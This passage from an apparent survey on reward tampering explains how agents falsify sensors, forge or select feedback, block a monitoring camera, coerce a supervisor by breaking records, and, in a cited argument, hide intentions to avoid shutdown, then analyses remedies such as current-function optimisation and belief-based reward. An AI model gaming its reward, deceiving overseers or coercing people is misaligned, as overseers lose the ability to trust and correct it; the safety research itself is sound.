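The threshold is two thirds for an agent that expects half the maximum reward, and about 0.91 for one that expects 90% of it. The more reward an agent expects from honest performance, the more certain it must be that the box exists before it will use it, but any agent that expects less than the maximum will use the box if it is sure enough.

The goal-seeking agent may use the box at a much lower P. It can reach its goal only once, and every step of delay halves the value of doing so. Suppose a sequence of three observations would satisfy the goal, and reaching it without the box takes eight steps. By Ring and Orseau's argument, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(3−8), or about 3%. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it makes fewer errors in learning that a box exists than in learning how the whole environment works, and it can then make its future inputs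 trivial to predict. Such inputs are useless to the knowledge-seeking agent, because a sequence it wrote itself contains no information about the outside world.

These are arguments rather than theorems, as Ring and Orseau acknowledge and *Model-based Utility Functions* repeats. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent applies to an optimal agent that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau only expect the learning version to behave similarly. Because the agent wants only to learn, it is also no use to someone who wants diamonds moved. Hibbard adds that its utility function is very specialised, whereas he was looking for a method that would suit many kinds of agents.

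The original box matches the diagram only for some agents. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so the box overwrites the reward itself rather than the data a reward function would use to calculate it. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls this a precise analogy to the rats with electrodes in their brains, whose actions also increased their reward. The goal-seeking agent is a better example of input tampering, because its utility function stays the same and evaluates false observations. Everitt and colleagues make the reinforcement-learning case fit the diagram by imagining an agent that builds the box around both itself and its implemented reward function.

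The delusion box also limits what an agent gains from protecting its goals. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not adopt a bogus utility function, but Ring and Orseau note that it would still use the box. It does not need to change its utility function, because the box lets it change its observations.

### Shared and separate sensors

An agent that falsifies its observations may also mislead itself. When the agent and the reward function share a sensor, O_2 affects reward along two routes:

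- O_2 → R_2
- O_2 → A_2 → S_3 → O_3 → R_3

As with the robot and its dirty lens, the direct route gives the agent a reason to falsify the observation, while the route through its next decision gives it a reason to keep the observation accurate. A fake diamond raises R_2, but an agent that can't see where it is going may choose a worse A_2 and lose reward later. Whether it tampers depends on which effect is larger.

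This restraint doesn't apply at the last step of an episode, when the agent has no further decision to make and accurate information has no value to it. In a diagram with three states, for example, O_3 leads only to R_3. Memory can also weaken the restraint. Four fakes cover the gridworld agent's entire view, but if the agent remembers the board, it can still find its way to the goal area.

An agent loses this restraint if it can falsify one part of a shared observation and leave the rest alone. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only the reward and keeps receiving information about the world. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace the whole observation with values they choose, which blinds them. Blindness does them no harm while they are immortal, but in the second half of the paper the environment can also rewrite an agent's code, and a blind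 agent cannot notice threats to itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent may first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the delusion box. In that case the need for information would delay the tampering, but the preparations could do more damage than the delusion.

With separate sensors, the modeller splits O_t into the agent's observation O^A_t and the reward function's observation O^R_t. Writing Θ^{OR}_t for the observation function of the reward sensor, the main routes are:

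- A_1 → Θ^{OR}_2 → O^R_2 → R_2
- O^A_2 → A_2 → S_3 → O^R_3 → R_3

No information link leaves O^R_2, so the agent can cover the reward camera and still see as well as before. Every route from O^A_2 to reward passes through the agent's later actions, so the agent has no reason to deceive itself. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the net incentive to tamper is stronger with separate sensors. They discuss this case only in remarks, but the graph supports their conclusion as long as it includes the arrow A_1 → Θ^{OR}_2. A designer who could place the reward camera beyond the agent's reach would delete that arrow, and separate sensors would then be an advantage.

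When a person provides the reward, that person and the agent normally have separate observations. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that hacks its supervisor's Facebook news feed and inserts stories about how much good it has done. The stories make the supervisor's picture of the world less accurate without affecting the agent's own.

### Who sets the intended range

Everitt and Hutter's report gives a clear case of input tampering by a surveillance agent. The agent earns reward when there is less crime, and it short-circuits its cameras so that they go black and show no crime. Committing or preventing a crime in front of a camera then makes no difference to the image. No sensible designer of a surveillance system would include this in the permitted range. Sharing the cameras with the reward function does not restrain the agent either, because it has no need to see the streets once a black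 image gives it all the reward it wants.

Turning the robot's head is the standard example of a permitted change. If the agent and the reward function share a camera on the head, every turn changes which objects affect the image. A diamond behind the robot has as little influence on the input as a crime in front of a disabled camera. Turning the head and disabling the camera therefore both count as changes under the footnote's test. Only the designer's intention distinguishes them, since the robot has to look around to do its job.

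A list of permitted values for Θ^O_t will not always capture that intention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and so might close its eyes. While they are closed, Θ^O_t has the same value whether the robot is blinking or has shut them permanently, so the designer would have to limit how long, or in what circumstances, they stay closed. The robot could still stare at a clean patch of floor with its eyes open, which is misleading but may keep Θ^O_t within its permitted values.

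Whether interfering with a sensor counts as reward input tampering also depends on which system uses the sensor. In a gridworld from *MONA*, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, although its designers want only one box there. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with a box and then push multiple boxes into the hole without ending the episode. This disables a monitor and exploits a badly chosen reward, but it is not input tampering, because the reward function does not use the camera and counts the boxes correctly throughout.

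Designers can hardly list every acceptable relationship in advance, so some researchers start from examples. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) concerns AI systems that manipulate several measurements at once to create the illusion of a good outcome. It assumes a trusted set of cases in which overseers understand the system's actions well enough to avoid tampering. A detector must then judge whether good measurements reflect a good outcome in a wider set of cases. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using images without sensor tampering to find out why a diamond normally appears on a vault camera. It then tests whether the same explanation holds for a new image. If the camera were showing a photograph of the diamond, the image would look right but the normal explanation would not hold.

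In both approaches, the designer chooses examples instead of setting a range of permitted values. Someone still has to certify that the examples are free of tampering, and the examples may not cover every legitimate change. If they all come from one camera, a detector may flag the first image from a replacement camera even though the diamond is still in the vault.

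## Where corrupted human feedback belongs

Many tasks are hard to score with a formula, so designers often have a program learn the reward function from people, who compare results, demonstrate the task or answer questions. An agent that can influence these people or their answers can influence what it is rewarded for. Everitt and Hutter imagine a city that lets an AI system manage its water, electricity, traffic and public funding according to preferences that residents submit on a website. While testing an improved version of the site, the system learns that it can submit any number of preferences itself. It soon approves all of its own actions, including submitting these approvals, and the residents' preferences count for less and less.

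This is feedback tampering, the corruption of the human data that train or update a reward function. It is hard to classify because the city's system only supplied false data and did not alter any program, which resembles input tampering, but the data changed the reward function. Everitt and his co-authors classified such cases differently in 2018, 2019 and 2021.

### Three classifications

In 2018, Everitt and Hutter drew a causal graph of each training set-up and sorted failures by the node that went wrong. For each node, they asked whether the agent could corrupt it and whether it could be misleading even if nobody corrupted it. For a learned reward function, they used separate headings for the reward signal, the program that learns the function, the agent's observations, the training data, the human and the human's own observations. They then grouped corruption of the data, the human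 and the human's observations as "data corruption". An agent may drug its supervisor, deceive them or forge their answers, but in each case the harm comes from bad training data.

The August 2019 version of the paper by Everitt and colleagues described three kinds of tampering: an agent could change the reward function's code, influence the training process that generates the function (feedback tampering), or falsify the function's input. The 2021 version has only two kinds. It treats feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering because, like rewriting the code, it influences the implemented function in an undesirable way.

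The first of these works, from 2018, uses an agent that forges a wireless update from its manufacturer as an example of a corrupted reward function. The last, from 2021, uses the same example to illustrate feedback tampering. The example fits both categories because an update can be described either as new code or as a message from the user about the task. Once feedback tampering counts as function tampering, the example is function tampering under either description.

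### The path through the feedback

Let D_t be the feedback that arrives at time t. A reward model, RM, turns all the feedback so far into a reward function:

- feedback: D_t ~ P(D_t | Θ^R_∗, S_t)
- learned reward function: Θ^R_t = RM(D_1, …, D_t)
- reward: R_t = R(S_t; Θ^R_t)

The feedback depends on the intended function Θ^R_∗, as any user correction does, and on the state, which includes whom the agent has asked and what it has shown them. Besides the intended path A_1 → S_2 → R_2, there is therefore a path from the agent's first action to the next reward through the feedback:

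A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → Θ^R_2 → R_2

The case for treating feedback separately is that designers *want* D_t to change Θ^R_t. Locking the feedback channel, as they might try to lock a file that should never change, would stop the learning. The reward model also works as designed even when the agent has chosen the data, so inspecting only the code would reveal nothing wrong.

Corrupting human feedback arguably counts as function tampering because it can have the same result as changing the reward function directly. An agent that forges a hundred comparisons in favour of rocks may end up with the same reward function as one that flips the rock parameter. The 2021 definition allows this classification, because the designer's conditions can cover the feedback as well as the code, and Everitt and colleagues name both as typical.

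Feedback is also an input, but to RM rather than to the reward function R. The difference becomes visible once the agent stops interfering. If it takes the fake diamonds off its lens, an empty goal area immediately scores zero again. But if it has taught the reward model that rocks are valuable, an accurate picture of a rock still earns reward. The 2021 classification therefore seems to describe what has gone wrong better, although it gives one name to failures that may need different remedies.

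The two kinds of tampering are easy to confuse. In one real case, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand so that, to a non-expert, it seemed to be holding the object. Everitt and Hutter listed this under misleading human observations, and the 2019 version of the later paper listed it under input tampering. But the agent was learning from human preferences, so the misleading view affected its reward through people's judgments and the reward model trained on them. By the 2021 definition, this is function tampering if the designers' conditions included that the people could tell whether the hand held the object.

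### When a person gives every reward

Some systems have no separate reward function. A person watches the agent and presses a button for each reward. Everitt and Hutter treat this as a special case of learning from feedback, in which each piece of data is a number and the reward predictor, RP, passes it on unchanged:

RP(o_t | r_t) = r_t

The feedback is then the reward itself, and there is no learned function for it to corrupt. Distinguishing reward function tampering from reward input tampering requires treating the person as the reward function. Most of the hypothetical examples in the 2018 report can be sorted this way, though some fit awkwardly.

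| What the agent does | What it affects | Closest classification |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a drug that makes its supervisor approve of anything | How the person judges | Function tampering |
| Inserts flattering stories into the supervisor's news feed | What the person sees | Input tampering |
| Implants false memories of its good deeds | What the person remembers | Function tampering, unless memory has its own node |
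| Bangs its head on a wall to press the reward button there | The reward signal | Neither, since it bypasses the person |
| Threatens the supervisor's record collection | What a low reward will cost the person | Gaming or function tampering |

In the last example, a household robot can't forge its reward, because the remote control needs a fingerprint and sends its signal over an encrypted channel. Instead, the robot breaks one of its owner's vinyl records whenever the reward is below the maximum. The owner understands the situation and still wants the same things, but gives the maximum reward to save the records. Everitt and Hutter conclude that people are misspecified reward functions for their own preferences, which would make the blackmail a case of gaming. A designer who had assumed that the owner would give rewards freely could reply that the robot violated that assumption, and so tampered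 with the reward function.

The deeper difficulty is that nobody can query a person about every possible future, whereas the 2021 paper describes an implemented reward function as an object with well-defined input-output behaviour, which one can query on any input. The agent also can't easily infer the person's preferences from the rewards, because very different preferences may explain the same rewards, especially if some are corrupt. Everitt and Hutter therefore favoured richer data, such as demonstrations and preference statements, which can also give information about situations other than the present one.

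### The expert and the fool

The 2019 version of the paper by Everitt and colleagues gives a numerical example of feedback tampering. A user wants either rocks or diamonds, each with probability 0.5. An expert always reports the user's preference truthfully, and a fool always says "rock". At each step, the agent can ask the expert, ask the fool, gather a rock or look for a diamond. Gathering a rock always succeeds, but looking for a diamond succeeds only one time in four.

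An episode has three states and two actions. In the first state the agent hears from the expert, so the first reward is always 0. After that, the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it has just gathered what the latest feedback specified, and 0 otherwise. Asking for feedback takes a step and earns no reward.

Suppose the user wants diamonds, so the expert says "diamond". If the agent looks for diamonds twice, it receives no new feedback, and its expected total is

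0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

If it asks the fool and then gathers a rock, the latest feedback is "rock" by the time it has the rock. Its total is

0 + 0 + 1 = 1.

The standard agent therefore asks the fool. An agent that scores the whole plan by the first feedback gives this policy a value of 0, because the expert said "diamond" and the plan produces only a rock.

| How the agent scores its plans | Look for diamonds twice | Ask the fool, then gather a rock |
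|---|---|---|
| By the latest feedback (standard agent) | 0.5 | 1 |
| By the first feedback | 0.5 | 0 |
| By the intended function, learned correctly | 0.5 | 0 |
| By the feedback that a safe policy would have received | 0.5 | 0 |

The standard agent would have an incentive to ask the fool even if diamonds were easier to find. In an episode of m states, with a probability p of finding a diamond at each attempt, looking for diamonds is worth (m − 1)p, while asking the fool once and then gathering rocks is worth m − 2. Even if p were 0.9, the agent would ask the fool in any episode of twelve or more states, because asking takes only one step and slightly raises the expected reward at every later step.

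The agent asks the fool only when the expert's answer makes reward hard to earn. If the expert says "rock", the agent can gather two rocks for a total reward of 2, and visiting the fool would only waste a step. A designer who tested the agent only with users who wanted rocks would therefore never see the problem.

In this example, the agent only chooses whom to ask for feedback, and nobody forges any. Under the reward model, the fool is a legitimate source. Whether this is tampering depends on whether the designer's conditions require the agent to learn only from people who know the task.

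### Learning the intended function directly

One remedy is to make the agent's reward depend on Θ^R_∗ itself. The agent doesn't know Θ^R_∗ and uses the feedback only as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues called this uninfluenceable reward modelling in 2019 and direct learning in 2021. It removes the arrow from D_t to the reward function in the diagram, so feedback can affect reward only through the agent's later actions. As with the robot's dirty lens, the agent's only instrumental goal for the feedback is then to make it more informative, in this case about the intended reward function.

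Bayes' rule gives the same result in another form. For any policy π and any candidate function θ,

E[P(Θ^R_∗ = θ | S_{1:m}, D_{1:m}) | π] = P(Θ^R_∗ = θ).

The agent's expected future belief equals its present belief, so it cannot plan to become more convinced that the user wants rocks. If it knows that the fool always says "rock", it learns nothing from hearing the fool say it.

For the agent to infer the intended reward function from feedback, the designer has to provide a prior over intended functions and a likelihood, the probability of each piece of feedback given the intended function and the circumstances. The agent can't learn the likelihood from its data, because it never observes Θ^R_∗ or the rewards that follow from it. One proposal derives the likelihood by assuming that users pursue their goals roughly rationally, choosing better actions more often. But feedback that the agent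 has corrupted may not look like the choices of a rational user.

Suppose the designer mistakenly models the expert and the fool as equally reliable and sometimes wrong. If the expert says "diamond" and the fool says "rock", the answers cancel out and the agent returns to its initial probability of 50% for each. A rock is then worth 0.5 in expectation and an attempt at a diamond only 0.125, so the agent gathers rocks for a user who wants diamonds. The agent follows the wrong advice even though it has no incentive to corrupt the feedback. Everitt and colleagues suggest making such an agent indifferent to changes in its likelihood, so that it doesn't resist when the designer corrects the mistake.

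A wrong likelihood can also lead the agent to dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Even with the right likelihood, the agent may seek information in unwelcome ways. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences.

### Scoring by counterfactual feedback

The other remedy keeps a reward model but trains it on feedback from a course of events that didn't happen. The designer chooses a safe policy, π^safe, which the agent does not optimise. The agent then works in three steps:

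1. It uses what it has learned about the world to predict the feedback D̃ that would have arrived under π^safe.
2. It gives D̃ to the reward model, which produces a reward function.
3. It uses that function to score the states that its own plan would lead to.

In the 2019 gridworld, the agent has explored the whole board and met both the expert and the fool. The safe policy stays in the left half, which contains only the expert. The agent predicts that this policy would have received the expert's answer, and uses that answer to score its plans. It gains nothing by asking the fool, because the fool's actual answer does not change what the expert would have said.

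The designer no longer has to specify how corrupted feedback arises, since the reward model uses only the feedback that would arise under a policy the designer trusts. But the designer must supply this safe policy, and the agent needs a causal model good enough to predict events under it. The mechanism that produces feedback must also work the same way in the real and imagined courses of events.

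A badly chosen safe policy can make corrupted feedback part of the agent's objective from the beginning. If π^safe asked the fool first and never returned to the expert, the agent in the numerical example would predict "rock" as the latest feedback. It would then gather two rocks and score 2 without having to visit the fool.

A safe policy that is too cautious may not uncover information the agent needs. Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent can't request a particular piece of information and has to rely on what the safe policy would have come across. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under π^safe, such as a warning about a danger that only the agent's own unusual plan created.

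### Learning processes that an agent can rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe more generally what both remedies aim for. A learning process ρ assigns a probability to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule η fixes the probabilities of the reward functions from the environment μ alone, so that

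P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ),

where ξ is the agent's prior over environments. The history then serves only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. Direct learning and counterfactual feedback both meet this definition. A weaker property, *unriggable*, requires only that the expected reward function be the same whatever policy the agent follows. Armstrong and colleagues compare a riggable process to one with an incentive for feedback tampering.

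Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the first answer as final. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine earns 1. In a small gridworld, the child starts next to the father, with the mother one square further away, and each move subtracts 0.1. They compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one whose safe policy is to ask the mother, and they took her answer as the correct reward function.

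| What the agent believes about the parents | Standard agent's plan | Value by its own reckoning | True value | True value for the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
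| They will agree, on either answer | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it already knows, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. In the second, it again knows the answer but avoids hearing it. As long as it asks nobody, its reward function remains an equal mixture of the two careers' rewards, and half the banker's reward exceeds the doctor's full reward. This case involves no false feedback, and neither does the case of a robot that avoids its user to escape a correction.

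The third row is unriggable, since each parent is equally likely to give either answer, but it is still influenceable. The agent asks the father because he is nearer, and goes wrong whenever the mother would have disagreed. In a more extreme example from the same paper, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent should be rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded for losing. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

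In 2018, Everitt and Hutter proposed a related safeguard, a test that permits a policy only if it leaves the reward predictor's expected future belief equal to its current belief. The test would forbid visiting a fool whose answer the agent can predict. But it would also forbid asking the expert if the agent can predict the expert's answer and the reward predictor can't. In some cases no policy would pass.

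Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious limitation because designers often collect feedback to correct mistakes they didn't foresee. To make the process uninfluenceable, they must decide in advance what counts as asking for feedback and whose answers count.

In *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Armstrong finds this framework nearly equivalent to the causal influence diagrams. The main difference is that the diagrams split each observation into data, which provide information about the reward function, and states, which the function scores. How feedback is classified depends on this split. If a system uses the same camera image to train its reward model and to calculate its current reward, the image is both feedback and input, and doctoring it can be both kinds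 of tampering.

### Biased feedback without reward-seeking

The agents discussed so far influence their feedback because doing so raises their reward. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes a language model that distorts its feedback without this motive. The setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model is then trained to increase its reward. The language model influences the reward model's training data because it writes the answers that people compare. The comparisons record only which answer people preferred, not why.

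The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to link quality with an irrelevant habit. They trained it to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a bad answer that didn't, with equal probability. Another language model, GPT-4.1, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. The highest-ranked answer became the preferred one in a training pair, with the lowest-ranked as the rejected one.

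In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Human judgments showed a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%. But when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" in 79.4% of cases. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings nevertheless gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of such pairs.

Further training raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19.4% to 100%, both with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and with direct preference optimisation, which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Sampling 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward raised the share from about 20% to 60%. This method also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and talk of self-preservation.

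The original gap in quality was artificially large because the researchers made the bad answers contain harmful instructions without warnings. But even when the biased answers were only slightly better, selection among 16 answers raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two types were about equally good, the share did not rise. Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and bias deliberately, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training.

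They distinguish their case from reward tampering because the manipulation reinforces unwanted behaviour instead of maximising reward. But the 2021 definition depends on the designers' conditions and does not mention motive. If the designers assumed that the answers would not tie quality to irrelevant traits, the model broke that condition, and this is function tampering. If they assumed only that the judges would be honest and that nobody would alter the data, every condition held and the reward model learned to reward the wrong things.

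The rules for reading a diagram are less help here because they identify instrumental goals, and the model learned its habit from the researchers before it received any reward from the reward model. Everitt and Hutter allowed for something similar in 2018 when they distinguished direct from indirect incentives for data corruption. With an indirect incentive, the agent prefers a policy for some other reason and corrupts the data as a by-product. They considered this dangerous mainly when the corrupted data lead the reward predictor to keep favouring the policy that produced them. Hahm and colleagues' model created such a loop, though it started from a trained habit rather than an incentive.

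Two further experiments separate the effect of the distorted reward function from that of the model's own tendencies. In one, the researchers trained a reward model on the biased comparisons and used it to train other models that had no link between quality and bias. The share of biased answers rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another. The distorted function was therefore harmful by itself, but the models trained with it had not produced the data that distorted it.

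In the other experiment, four independent reward models scored the original model's answers. All four gave higher scores to answers without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. Selecting the highest-scoring answers still made the bias more common, because the biased answers were better in other respects. This happened without any tampering with the reward function. Counterfactual feedback could have the same problem. It also relies on a reward function that the agent's own answers have not shaped, and such a function may be free of the bias but still reward it whenever the agent's best answers contain it.

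Existing defences mostly reduced the bias by giving up some of the improvement in quality. Two reward models designed to resist misleading patterns limited biased answers to at most 59% and 67%, but the models trained with them beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third design, the share of biased answers reached 100%, and the trained model won more than 90% of comparisons. Collecting new preference comparisons after each round of training suppressed most of the amplification by the fifth round, but quality again improved more slowly. By then nearly all the new answers mentioned "AI", so the preferred and rejected answers usually shared the bias and the comparisons no longer favoured it.

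## Why each kind needs its own remedy

Direct learning and counterfactual feedback protect the process by which an agent learns its reward function from people. They don't stop the agent from falsifying the input to the finished function, and many agents instead have a programmed function that they could rewrite. The remedy for rewriting the function and the remedy for falsifying its input each remove one tampering path from the causal influence diagram and leave the other in place. This is the main reason for drawing the reward function and the observation function as separate nodes.

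### Scoring the future with today's function

When a standard agent chooses an action at time k, it adds up the rewards it expects at each later time t. Each reward will come from whatever function is in place at that time, so the agent maximises the expected sum of

R(S_t; Θ^R_t).

Current-function optimisation changes one subscript:

R(S_t; Θ^R_k).

The agent still predicts which states a plan would lead to, but it scores them all with the current reward function. Since Θ^R_k already exists when the agent chooses A_k, no action can change it. In the diagram, an arrow from Θ^R_1 to R_2 replaces the one from Θ^R_2 to R_2, which removes the path A_1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2.

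In the gridworld with parameter tiles, an agent with a diamond in the goal area and ten states left could earn 10 by stopping, or 16 by flipping the rock parameter and fetching a rock. If the detour is scored with the current parameters, it earns 1 in each of the first four states and 0 in the other six, for a total of 4, so the agent leaves the tile alone.

Everitt and Hutter called this method simulation optimisation. A standard agent simulates the rewards it will receive, whereas the modified agent simulates future histories and evaluates them with its present reward function. They proved that a history in which every reward is 1 is optimal for the standard agent, however it came about. For the modified agent, such a history is optimal only if the present function also rates it as optimal. The method also removes the incentive to overwrite the reward signal directly, because the signal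 no longer appears in the objective.

The agent must be able to run the reward function on states it has only imagined, an ability Everitt and colleagues call query access. This is usually feasible because the function is a computer program, but the program must accept the agent's predictions as input. Designers can train the function on the agent's own representation of the world, or define it on observations and have the agent predict those.

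Planning with a learned model does not by itself prevent reward function tampering. Many agents learn to predict rewards from past rewards. If such an agent wanders onto the parameter tiles a few times, it may learn that flipping them leads to high reward and then plan to do it again. Current-function optimisation looks much like this method, but it evaluates plans with the current reward function, which does not include the effects of tampering as the learned predictor does.

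A designer might prefer the agent to optimise the *initial* function throughout. The agent would then have to remember that function, and something could alter the memory. In practice, it would optimise its current memory of the initial function, which raises much the same issues.

### Rewards that use the history or the agent's beliefs

Current-function optimisation does not stop an agent from feeding the reward function a false image, because the current function would also give that image a high score. One remedy is a history-based reward, which depends on all the observations and actions so far instead of only the latest observation. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, such a function could detect that the agent had visited the tile that adds fakes, and subtract the fakes from the count.

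A history-based reward works only against tampering that the function can detect. It also cannot penalise an agent that has already replaced the function. The new function may receive a complete and accurate record of the replacement and still return the maximum reward.

Belief-based reward instead uses the agent's own estimate of the state of the world. Hibbard proposed it in *Model-based Utility Functions* and illustrated it with his dogs. He could not see them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged their happiness from that belief. Watching a film would change what he saw but would not mislead him about the dogs, because he knew films were make-believe.

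In Hibbard's formal version, the agent learns a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. Let z be a possible sequence of the model's internal states, and let u_q(h, z) be the utility if that sequence occurred. The agent weights each possibility by its probability:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

For the gridworld agent, this could be the expected number of real diamonds in the goal area, given everything it has done and seen. Taping fakes to the lens would not change that number, so the plan that earned 40 in a 20-state episode would now earn 0. Pushing in the real diamond would still earn 18.

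The history has to include actions as well as observations, because otherwise the agent could not account for having blocked its own view. Ring and Orseau argue that agents will use a delusion box, but their arguments concern utility functions defined on observations alone, so Hibbard's result does not contradict them.

Hibbard supported the proposal with two small examples rather than a general proof. In one, a variable takes a random value, true or false, every four steps and keeps it in between. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly, and it can replace its observation of the variable with anything. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average reward of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it blocks its view permanently, the average falls to 0.5. Blocking its view for a few steps between changes would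 not change the average.

In the other example, the agent must match a variable it can't observe, and infers its value from two others that it can observe. At each step there is a 1% chance that the usual pattern breaks, so old observations become less reliable and the agent has a reason to keep watching. In a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to watch. It would have no reason either to falsify its observations or to keep them accurate.

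Hibbard later pointed out, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that a utility function defined on a learned model must depend on the whole history, because the model does. Belief-based reward is therefore a history-based reward in which the agent's own model interprets the history. Using the agent's model has an advantage over using a fixed program that looks for known tricks, because an agent that can work out a new way to fool its camera can usually also predict that the camera will be fooled.

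### Work, rewrite or cover

In this invented one-step example, the reward function gives 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. The agent can work, which finishes the task with probability 0.8, rewrite the reward function to return 1 for any input, or cover the sensor with a picture of a finished task. Rewriting and covering always succeed but leave the task undone.

| How the agent scores its options | Work | Rewrite the function | Cover the sensor |
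|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Current-function optimisation only | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Belief-based reward only | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Both remedies | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

With only current-function optimisation, the agent covers its sensor, because the original function scores the picture the agent expects the sensor to send and returns 1. If the agent has only belief-based reward, it rewrites the function to return 1 even when the input is an accurate belief that the task is undone. In both cases the task is never finished, just as with no remedy. A designer who tested only for rewriting would see the problem disappear after installing current-function optimisation, while the agent covered its sensor instead.

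One remedy may be enough if the other kind of tampering takes enough effort. Suppose the effort of covering the sensor reduces the value of doing so by 0.3, to 0.7. An agent with current-function optimisation then prefers to work. But on a harder task, where work has a 0.6 chance of success, it would cover the sensor. A single remedy can therefore prevent tampering in tests on easy tasks and fail later on harder ones, even if the agent hasn't changed.

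The standard agent's incentive to tamper grows with time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering is a uniquely rational solution for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. Such an agent could receive the maximum reward at every step, forever, instead of only when it satisfied a request. People might shut it down if they noticed, so it would have reason to hide its intentions until it could stop them. This argument applies to the standard agent's objective, but an agent with both remedies would see no gain in tampering if the remedies' assumptions held.

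A diagram that combines the two changeable nodes contains both tampering paths:

- A_1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2
- A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2

Current-function optimisation removes the arrow Θ^R_2 → R_2, which cuts only the path through the reward function. Belief-based reward removes O_2 → R_2 and makes the reward depend on S_2 instead, here the agent's belief about the state. This cuts only the path through the observation. If a single node stood for the whole reward process, the diagram would have one tampering path and could not represent an agent with only one of the two remedies.

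An agent with both remedies chooses its action at time k as follows:

1. It infers the present state of the world from its past observations and actions.
2. It predicts the later states S_t that would follow under each policy it is considering.
3. It scores each predicted state as R(S_t; Θ^R_k).
4. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest expected total.

Step 3 uses both remedies by applying the current reward function to a predicted state instead of a predicted observation. Everitt and colleagues note that such design choices are independent, so designers can combine them in different ways.

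### Why the sensor needs a different remedy

The two tampering paths look alike, so one might expect the same trick to work on both. An agent could score the future with today's observation function as well as today's reward function:

R(O(S_t; Θ^O_k); Θ^R_k)

Covering the lens tomorrow would then earn nothing, because the agent would score tomorrow's state as today's uncovered lens would show it. Everitt and colleagues considered this approach but rejected it as impractical. The reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, and an agent can run it on an image that no camera has taken. But the relation between the world and the sensor's data is usually very complex and outside the designer's control, so no one can supply a program that returns the correct image for every possible state of the world.

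The agent could learn an approximation of this relation. But to use it, the agent would first have to predict the state of the world, and it could then base the reward on that state directly, as belief-based reward does. Freezing the observation function would also interfere with legitimate changes. A robot facing a wall would score every future as if its camera were still pointing at the wall, so it would see no value in moving diamonds behind it.

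### Three assumptions about the reward function

Current-function optimisation removes the agent's incentive to change its reward function only if the function is private, is uninformative about the world, and scores only states.

A reward function is private if it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This condition fails when players can read one another's code, and it might also fail for a robot with an outside supplier. Suppose the supplier sends diamonds only to robots whose reward program contains a certain clause. A robot whose current reward function rewards diamonds then has a reason to insert the clause, even if its designers forbid it. In the diagram, the supplier's rule adds an arrow from Θ^R_2 to S_3, which creates a new path to the reward.

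A reward function that carries information gives the agent another motive to tamper with it. For example, a robot that can't remember which rooms it has searched, but can read its reward parameters, could flip a parameter to record that a room is empty. Because the robot evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function, it may be willing to corrupt its later reward function to leave itself this note. Its incentive is to make the parameter more informative about the rooms, regardless of what the parameter rewards.

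The assumption that the reward function scores only states fails if today's function refers to later reward functions. For example, the chess agent takes its utility from the latest reward, so its current function gives a high score to a future in which the agent has rewritten the scoring program. The opposite problem arises when a function penalises any later edit to itself, which gives the agent a reason to block even its user's corrections. Everitt and Hutter at first excluded both cases by assuming that the function neither rewards nor punishes its own corruption.

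### Planning for a new objective or ignoring it

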